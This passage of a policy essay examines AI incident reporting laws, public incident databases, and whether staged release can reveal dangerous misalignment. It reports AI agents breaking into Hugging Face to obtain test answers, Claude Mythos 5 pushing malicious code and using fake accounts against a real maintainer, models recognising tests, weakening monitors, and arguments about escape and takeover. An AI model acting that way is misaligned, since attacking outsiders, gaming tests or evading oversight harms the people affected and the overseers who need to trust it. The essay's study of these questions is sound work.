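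Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. According to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions". OpenAI could reply that it never intended a real-world test. The Commission could answer that the agents attacked real companies, and that the exemption fits the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release. If the lawyers are right, the act won't require developers to report many of the incidents that occur when they test new models with the safeguards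 off.

### Public incident databases

Two large public databases collect reports of AI failures. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and relies heavily on press reports. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, it held 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents by October 2025. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other, the AI Incidents Monitor. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the monitor uses machine learning to find incidents in the news and estimate how much harm they did.

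Both collections cover far more kinds of harm than the state laws do, from faulty facial recognition to fraud with faked videos. They also don't depend on companies reporting their own incidents. But they mostly contain incidents that journalists noticed and chose to cover, so they miss small failures, failures that companies fix quietly, and harms that nobody connects with AI.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used the AI Incident Database to study how far real incidents trigger legal and voluntary safeguards. They started with 1,365 records and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026 in which a system failed in use, excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used a program to search the incident records for signs that companies had followed the EU AI Act, European data-protection law, and a voluntary framework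 from the US standards agency NIST. For example, the program counted words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system.

In 77% of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Among incidents serious enough to fall under Article 73, they found no evidence of a report to an authority in 83%. But companies often acted once a failure became public, and 57.5% of the incidents ended with a recall, suspension or removal.

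These figures show that outsiders usually can't tell from public sources whether anyone was monitoring a system. They don't measure how often companies broke the law or would have broken it, because the EU's duties were not yet binding when these incidents happened, and a newspaper has little reason to mention a company's monitoring plan or a confidential report to a regulator. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect poor documentation rather than a failure to act.

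Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that journalists, users and other outsiders detected. Mumtaz and colleagues caution that the companies that detected their own incidents may simply have been better run. A more basic problem is that the program used the way an incident came to light as part of its evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company detected itself was likely to score well by definition. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether monitoring improves anything else.

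*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to apply methods from the study of epidemics to AI incidents. Health officials never know about every case of a disease, so they correct for late reports, compare cases with the size of the population, and judge whether an outbreak is growing, stable or under control. The study similarly adjusts AI incident counts for reporting delays, media attention and exposure, then assigns each period to one of six phases, from no known incidents to rare incidents under effective control.

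The researchers could check the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report the cars' collisions and mileage. If the database tracked safety well, its monthly count of incidents should have risen and fallen with the official count of collisions. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. When the researchers used each source separately to sort the months into phases, the results agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

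The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, which also includes crashes outside California and cars with a human driver in charge. Still, a regulator who relied on the database would have had a poor idea of what was happening on California's roads. More than half of the months in the full record had no incidents, and reports came an average of 170 days after the incident. The database count stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, even as companies drove more miles. Incidents per mile therefore seemed to fall, but this is visible only with the mileage data, and the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

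The researchers also looked at 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic faked images, video or audio. No authority counts how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers estimated exposure from the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the website GitHub. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged, and it remained high for the next 43 months.

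The jump persisted when the researchers changed several of their assumptions, including how quickly old bookmarks lose their value. But every version relied on bookmarks, which are a weak measure of use. One person can make thousands of deepfakes, and most users of a commercial app will never visit GitHub. The researchers say the results describe how reporting changed relative to the tools' availability, not the risk of each use.

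Such findings can easily seem firmer than they are. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study". The public wants to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous, and a count of incidents can seem to answer that question.

### Turning reports into evidence of safety

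Mandatory reports, like the databases, lack a denominator. The California Legislature's rules require a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not how much work the model had done. Suppose one developer reports six incidents and another reports two. If the first developer's agents completed 600 million tasks and the second's completed 50 million, the rates are 1 and 4 per 100 million tasks. Officials couldn't tell from the reports that the second developer's rate is four times as high.

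The European code requires much more detail about what went wrong, which can help other developers avoid the same failure. But none of the items in the Future of Life Institute's summary measures exposure. Regulators could easily fix this for hosted models by having developers report how many tasks each version performed every month and which tools and permissions were involved.

Another weakness is that the duty to report falls on the company with the most to lose from it. Even an honest developer can report only what it discovers, so one that monitors its models badly will report fewer incidents and may look safer than a careful competitor. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, but fines don't help if the developer never noticed the incident.

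The Hugging Face attack shows why victims can't fill this gap alone. Hugging Face knew what had happened to its servers and OpenAI had the records that could show which models were responsible, so neither could explain the whole incident without the other. A regulator could have matched their reports if victims and developers both had to report to it promptly and someone had the job of comparing what they sent.

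Employees are another source of reports. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company has no duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, and that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. If the danger was grave enough, an OpenAI employee who reported the agents' behaviour in June might therefore have had some legal protection, but an outside tester would have had none.

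Because the thresholds are high, officials also receive evidence too late. A state that hears only about deaths and disasters will have few cases to study, and if it receives no reports, it will know almost nothing about how close developers have come to a disaster. The agents' unauthorised use of the internet in May was minor, but it involved part of the same behaviour as the later attack. Investigators in other industries study near misses for this reason.

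Incident reporting for AI has to begin before release, since OpenAI's research model harmed other companies before it had any customers. The state laws cover internal use but apply the same high thresholds to it, so a developer could begin a staged release with no reportable incidents even though its model had already attacked outsiders during testing.

### The case for narrow thresholds

There are good reasons to limit what companies must report. A company can't comply reliably with a vague rule, and its lawyers may respond by reporting either trivial events or almost nothing. Death, injury and a billion dollars of damage are at least fairly easy to recognise. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". The legislature then aligned the act with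 California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A low threshold could also produce more reports than officials can review. Suppose a developer's agents perform a billion tasks a month, and its monitoring software flags 1 in 10,000 for breaking a rule. If every flag required a report, the state would receive 100,000 a month from that company alone. An official who reviewed 20 each working day would get through about 400 a month, so the state would need about 250 reviewers. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to run a mandatory reporting scheme, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. They also warn that companies may tire of reporting the same event to several authorities in different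 forms.

Keeping incident reports confidential also has benefits. A detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone else make a model escape, especially before developers have fixed the weakness. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors and opposing lawyers won't read the report. NASA collects confidential safety reports from the aviation industry for the US aviation regulator, partly to encourage people to come forward. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the European Commission has tried to reassure companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although it is unclear whether this will hold in practice.

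Strict reporting rules could discourage testing. Developers run hacking tests with the safeguards off to find dangerous behaviour before criminals or customers do. If they had to report every alarming result to a regulator, some might choose easier tests. Reporting rules can therefore reasonably exclude misbehaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as it stays inside the test.

These arguments justify limiting the number of reports, but not restricting them to deaths or disasters. A model gaining unauthorised access to someone else's computer, the theft of a model's weights, and a model leaving its test environment are all triggers as clear as an injury, and each should produce few enough reports for officials to read every one. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that regulators match paperwork to the severity of the incident. For AI agents, developers could report these serious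 events individually within days and send monthly totals for minor ones, much as self-driving car companies already do with crashes.

Officials can also keep dangerous details secret without hiding the whole incident. A regulator could privately warn other developers about a training method that rewards agents for breaking out, then publish a fuller account after those developers had dealt with it. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify*, expect incidents involving unauthorised access to become more frequent and consequential, and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious ones. Under the present definitions, California's first yearly summary, due in 2027, may not include any incidents from 2026, even though three developers disclosed that year that their models had broken into real systems.

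## Would a dangerously misaligned system reveal itself after release?

A drug acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but an AI system can detect signs of testing and may behave differently in response. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face left traces for investigators to find, but a misaligned system that behaved well until it had enough power to succeed would leave no such traces before then.

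A dangerously misaligned system need not have been scheming from the start. If training rewards good behaviour only where testers can catch bad behaviour, it doesn't determine what the model will do elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, distinguishes between what a model can do and whether it will misbehave given the opportunity, and considers the second a significantly harder scientific problem.

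### What a clean record can't separate

Suppose evaluators have two hypotheses about the server agent. Either it is aligned and will behave well whatever powers it has, or it is misaligned and will behave well only until it judges that it could succeed at something else. Before the trial, they put the chance of misalignment at 5%, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of alignment. Bayes' theorem gives the odds after the trial:

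$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{clean trial})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{clean trial})} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \frac{P(\text{clean trial} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{clean trial} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

If the trial gives the agent too little power to succeed, a clean trial is certain under both hypotheses. The last fraction is then 1, and the odds are still 19 to 1 after a thousand tasks or a billion. The rule of three still holds, so a million clean tasks do show that the agent rarely misbehaves under trial conditions, but general access would change those conditions.

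Adding stages helps less than it seems to. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, is equally likely to act on it at any of five stages, each of which gives it more power. The chance that it does so at the first stage is 1%. Four clean stages would reduce the chance of misalignment to about 1%, but a misaligned agent that had passed them would act at the fifth. The regulator therefore takes a risk of about 1% at every stage, while the damage the agent could do keeps growing.

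The evidence improves quickly if a misaligned agent sometimes slips, meaning it misbehaves during the trial where reviewers can see it. If it slips at a rate of $s$ per task, its chance of completing $n$ tasks without slipping is about $e^{-sn}$. The table shows the probability that the agent is misaligned after a trial with no slips, if that probability was 5% beforehand.

| How often a misaligned agent slips | After 1 million clean tasks | After 10 million | After 100 million |
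|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Once in 100 million tasks | 4.95% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Once in 10 million tasks | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.0002% |
| Once in a million tasks | 1.9% | 0.0002% | Practically zero |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every slip.

Evaluators learn far more from a suspicious incident than from a clean task. Aligned agents also make mistakes, so suppose that an aligned agent causes a suspicious incident once in 10 million tasks and a misaligned one once in a million. A single incident then raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to about 34%, and a second raises it to 84%, ignoring the clean tasks in between. How much regulators can learn from a trial depends on how often misaligned systems cause such incidents.

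### The case that misalignment shows

So far, misaligned models have often shown their misalignment after release. For example, OpenAI was able to start removing the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days because the model flattered people openly in ordinary conversations, whether or not anyone was checking.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI was testing the hacking ability of several models with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

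On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that the attack caused no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. The researchers simulated the moment before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly with all 16 present, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit statement that it should not attack,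 it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would do harm. The researchers also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

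| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
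| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that didn't support its answer, and every clearly invalid reason favoured the conclusion that would let it continue. They suspect that training too strongly favoured completing tasks, but their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of the training.

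Other developers have also had visible failures. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after incidents in which it misbehaved, and rebuilt the safeguards before resuming.

These cases support an optimistic view of monitoring. A misaligned system waiting to act would have to judge its situation correctly across millions of tasks, in many copies, without once acting too early. Current models are erratic, and developers keep records of much of the models' output. If dangerous misalignment develops from faults these models already have, its early forms should show up in those records.

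However, a model that is too eager to finish its task has no reason to wait, because breaking a rule helps with the task it is doing now. Frequent rule-breaking by such models is weak evidence about a system that could better achieve its aim by waiting. Mythos 5 was also in an unusually permissive setting. Its behaviour there would have been easy to miss in a limited release where it had fewer powers and its safeguards were on.

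### Why it may stop showing

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both finished the 100 exercises without attempting an attack. A regulator who saw only the counts would consider them equally safe, but the models reasoned differently. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers, which a more capable model might overcome, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Opus 5.5's reason sounds better, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

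The lower attack rates could therefore mean that Anthropic's training had improved the models, or that the models had become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about which explanation is right. The institute's researchers say they can't confidently attribute the lower rates to better alignment, and that seems right on this evidence.

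A model that recognises a test may also behave worse in it than it would in real use. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tools were returning invented results. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case its 32% attack rate would overstate the danger. But in July, Mythos 5 claimed much the same when real people were involved, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

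Earlier research had already raised the problem that a model may behave better because it recognizes a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes a method that reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across 26 tests. Over the same training, the share of runs in which o3's output mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. That increase could account for only about 2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell. Recognition that the model didn't put into words could explain some of the rest.

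The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than a year earlier, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI also acknowledges that current models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment tests.

Slips may also become harder to notice. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties this review depends on were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic concluded one of its monitors would probably have missed a separate incident involving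 Mythos 5.

A future clean record could therefore mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the tests, or that reviewers overlooked its slips, and counting more clean tasks won't show which. None of this proves that any current model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

### Records from ordinary use

Real use gives a model fewer artificial clues than a test does, and the developer can search its records long after the event. But a search can miss incidents. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for hacking tests in which its Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August the company discovered that it had missed some transcripts, including one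 from January that contained a fourth incident, which had gone undetected for seven months.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But many of the transcripts came from tests and training rather than from customers. Anthropic was also looking for a kind of failure it already knew about, and it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

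Real failures can also improve tests. OpenAI turned its incidents with the long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. A surrogate endpoint needs this kind of check, but the check can't validate a test for a type of misbehaviour that no model has yet displayed.

Developers also rely on experience with earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives that experience as one reason to think that its models are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. The company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment confined to certain situations may be harder to find than it expects. The second limitation is more troubling, because experience with an older model that couldn't wait for a good opportunity is weak evidence about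 a newer one that can.

Outsiders can rarely check these arguments against the records. OpenAI points out that user conversations are private, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case on behalf of the evaluation group METR, but they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future.

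### Comparing tests with real use

A model that behaved well only for testers should behave worse after deployment. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looked for this in six OpenAI models, comparing how they handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations after deployment. All six behaved better in deployment than in the tests.

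The gaps seem to exist partly because models misunderstood what the tests were for. They were largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its results didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

This is good evidence that these six models weren't behaving well only because they were being tested. But the real situations in the comparison were ones OpenAI already allowed its agents to enter. A misaligned agent waiting for greater powers would behave well in both the tests and those situations, so the comparison would show no difference.

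The simulation method that Williams and colleagues used has the same limit. It has a new model continue real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test, and OpenAI says this seems to make the model significantly less likely to recognize that it is being tested. But OpenAI also acknowledges that the method represents only risks above a certain frequency in current use. If no agent yet controls a national power grid, the sample won't include a conversation in which one does.

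*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* objects more generally that evaluators need data from real deployment to check whether an indirect measure of recognition works, such as one based on a model's written reasoning or internal activity. Evaluators would have to grant a model the most dangerous powers before they could collect those data for them.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers could detect misalignment by studying a model's internal workings, without waiting for it to act. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers identified patterns of internal activity that had become stronger during alignment training, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model talked less about being in a test and misbehaved more, so at least some of its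 good behaviour had depended on recognising that it was being tested.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on a later model, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing one pattern moderately increased misbehaviour, though the rate stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. Random changes to the model's activity had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come from general damage to the model.

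In the server agent example, this kind of experiment could lower the estimated chance of misalignment, which a billion clean tasks could not do. If suppressing recognition would make a misaligned agent misbehave 80% of the time, and the agent still behaves well, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 5% to about 1%. If suppression would make a misaligned agent misbehave only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 4.5%.

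Nobody knows the right percentage for a dangerous model. Researchers could estimate it by training hidden misbehaviour into many models and having investigators look for it without knowing which models have it, much as AI developers could plant known harms in a server agent's logs. The estimate would apply to misbehaviour that arose naturally in training only if that were about as easy to expose. A model could also track its opportunities to misbehave through a pattern that researchers hadn't identified, and suppressing the model's recognition of tests would then leave that pattern intact.

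## Can we learn about catastrophes before one happens?

People could correct the mistake over rofecoxib because most patients survived and Merck could stop selling the drug, but this would be impossible if an AI system killed everyone or took permanent control.

### The argument from irreversibility

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that people can't handle such risks by trial and error, because they would have no chance to learn from the error. Applied to the staged release of AI, the argument runs as follows:

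1. To learn from a failure after approval, people must survive it and still be able to correct or withdraw the system.
2. The worst failure of a misaligned AI system would leave nobody able to do that.
3. All evidence about the worst failure must therefore come from earlier events.
4. A system can cause the worst failure only once it is powerful enough to defeat human resistance, which earlier, weaker systems never were.
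5. Good behaviour by weaker systems, or by the same system with fewer powers, is therefore poor evidence of how a system will behave once it has that much power.
6. So a regulator can't establish safety against the worst failure by releasing systems in stages and watching them.

Almost everyone accepts that we can't learn from our own extinction, but people disagree about how much we can learn from weaker AI systems. The answer depends on whether failures grow gradually, whether smaller failures share causes with the worst one, and whether anyone acts on warnings.

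Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known pessimist. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that people must align artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thought people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is how science usually works. For example, researchers built neural networks around the sigmoid function for decades before a simpler one, the ReLU, became popular. Yudkowsky expects the first critical try to rely on the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

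Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe a gap between the time when engineers can still test and repair an AI and the time after it becomes able to overpower humanity. One of their comparisons is with space probes, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't physically repair after launch. Some probes have been lost to faults that testing missed, though a space agency can at least build another.

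### Gradual progress and sudden failure

OpenAI defended the opposite view in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company says it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, in which case developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now gives this as its reason for delaying the release of the full GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can make each system safer by learning from the one before, and society has time to adapt.

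The company cautioned that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for ordinary release, in which case it might test them in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only their outputs.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in its post "How we think about safety and alignment". He also thought the post subtly favoured releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would reverse the burden of proof in drug approval, where the manufacturer has to make the case for release. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait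 until they know how to prevent it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the assumption that AI progress would have no phase changes.

OpenAI's chief scientist has since described less gradual progress. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) expects the systems of the next few years to bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones and to play a growing part in developing their successors. He calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. These claims are compatible with a continuous series of systems, but the more each system differs from the last, the less developers can infer from its predecessor's record.

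Danger can rise steeply even when ability improves smoothly. Suppose the server agent would have to get past ten independent safeguards to escape human control. The table shows how the chance of escape rises as new versions get better at defeating each safeguard.

| Chance of defeating each safeguard | Chance of defeating all ten | Failed attempts for each success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
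| 60% | 0.6% | About 160 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 34 |
| 80% | 11% | 8 |
| 90% | 35% | 2 |

The agent's skill at each safeguard less than doubles, but its chance of escaping rises more than 350-fold. OpenAI's view still holds up fairly well if agents try to escape whenever they want something outside, because early versions would fail about a thousand times for every success and developers could study those failures. How much they could learn would depend on whether agents took years or weeks to improve from 50% to 90% at each safeguard. But if a misaligned agent conceals its aims until it is likely to succeed, developers won't see those early failures.

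### What weaker systems can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky in 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which accepted much of the pessimistic case. He thought AI systems could plausibly disempower humanity in an abrupt "coup", perhaps with no clear warning beforehand that convinced everyone, and he agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

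But Christiano accused Yudkowsky of shifting from that claim to another, that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before the critical try. He argued that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failure, and standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they couldn't yet meet. He also thought they could study in advance how an AI might learn to look aligned in order to deceive its developers. Anthropic's later experiments suppressing Claude's recognition of tests are an example of this kind of work.

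Christiano also doubted that a system with decisive power would appear without recognisable predecessors. Developers train models to do impressive things, so training works against any system that hides its abilities. Before an AI can design a devastating new technology, people should already have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to expect warning about AI capabilities, but it is less reassuring about how AI systems will choose to act.

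We can learn about a catastrophe from a smaller failure only to the extent that the two share causes. When the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 to find test answers, they showed that they could leave a test environment and would break rules to finish a task. A catastrophe might require both of those and also an aim that outlasts the task, but the incident didn't reveal such an aim. Suppose only half the risk of catastrophe comes from faults that also cause small failures. Developers could eliminate every small failure, and the other half of the risk would remain even though the record showed no failures.

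Christiano worried most about incentives. People usually settle technical disputes by seeing what works, and an aircraft maker whose planes crash has to find out why. But AI developers can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He thought this made the institutional problem vastly harder without making the scientific one much harder. He had once given humanity even odds of responding well to a new, very large danger, but COVID made him less confident.

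### Trial and error, and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the classic defence of trial and error, *Searching for Safety* (1988), with hazards such as chemicals and nuclear power in mind. He attacked the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until they have shown that it will do no harm. People discover many dangers only by trying things, so this rule prevents them from learning about those dangers. It also deprives them of benefits, including safer replacements for dangerous products already in use.

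Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with harm once it appears. He favoured anticipation when people know which danger is coming and what to do about it. When they don't, money spent on the wrong prediction can't be spent on the danger that arrives. He argued that society then does better to run many small trials, correct errors while they are small, and keep general resources such as wealth and knowledge in reserve.

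This is a strong argument for releasing most AI systems in stages, but it only holds if the errors are small enough to survive. Wildavsky and Yudkowsky could agree that small trials are valuable and still disagree about whether anyone can keep a trial small when the system is able to escape from it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan apply the idea of resilience to advanced AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want society to depend on every model being aligned. They favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. They also think that people and organisations change slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the background to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*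 (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

To get early warnings, Kapoor and colleagues plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, because many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI improving itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents produced.

Resilience matters to the argument from irreversibility because it can let people survive and study some failures that might otherwise be final, though it can't help them learn from extinction. If a hostile agent shuts down a power grid that operators can restart by hand, engineers can restore the power and investigate. Without manual controls, the same attack might leave a country unable to recover.

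It is less clear that slow institutions offer much protection. A hospital may take years to decide to let an AI agent run its servers, but that delay doesn't stop an agent from breaking into them. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that no ordinary defence would hold against a system far more intelligent than its opponents. Kapoor and colleagues reject that picture of an all-powerful superintelligence, so the disagreement about resilience is largely about how capable AI will become and how much capability alone can achieve.

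### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

Nuclear engineers have a method for learning about disasters that haven't happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, collects reports of equipment failures and other problems at power plants. For each serious one, analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to damage to the reactor's core, where the fuel is. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor, broadly, as an event that carried at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage. If the chance was at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC calls the event a significant precursor and reports it to Congress.

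Analysts use a risk model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that lead to core damage and the probability of each failure. They change the model to match the event by marking what broke as failed and leaving every other probability as it was. If the reactor had to shut down suddenly, they calculate the chance of core damage from that point. If a safety system was broken but wasn't needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during the time the system was broken.

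Take an invented plant with two emergency diesel generators. During a routine test, staff discover that one of them has been unable to run for 90 days. Core damage would have required four other things to happen in that time:

| What else had to go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid (3% a year, over 90 days) | 0.0074 |
| The second generator fails | 0.04 |
| The crew can't restore power in time | 0.2 |
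| A steam-driven backup pump fails | 0.1 |

Multiplying these gives

$$0.0074 \times 0.04 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-6}$$

If the first generator had been working, it would also have had to fail, which has a probability of 0.04, so the usual risk over 90 days is about 0.24 in a million. The fault therefore raised the risk by about 5.7 in a million. The event is a precursor, even though the power stayed on and nobody could have noticed any danger.

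Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If the second generator was out for maintenance during five of those 90 days, the risk on those days was far higher than a reader would infer from two separate reports.

Nuclear plants sent in 165 reports in 2024, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 were accident precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that was not in the reports. One of the ten was a power cut at the South Texas plant in July, when the reactor shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 4 in a million.

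Over the ten years to 2024, the NRC identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Each of those two carried a chance of core damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the total for all 74 was roughly between 3 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000.

No American reactor suffered core damage in that decade. By the rule of three, the clean record alone can't rule out an average of three such accidents every ten years. The precursors suggest a rate at least a thousand times lower. The extra information comes from the plant models, so it is only as accurate as they are. If a model omits a route to core damage, the estimate will be too low, and events along that route may not register as precursors. *The fair reward problem* (2019) notes that few other industries have models as mature and detailed as these.

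### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

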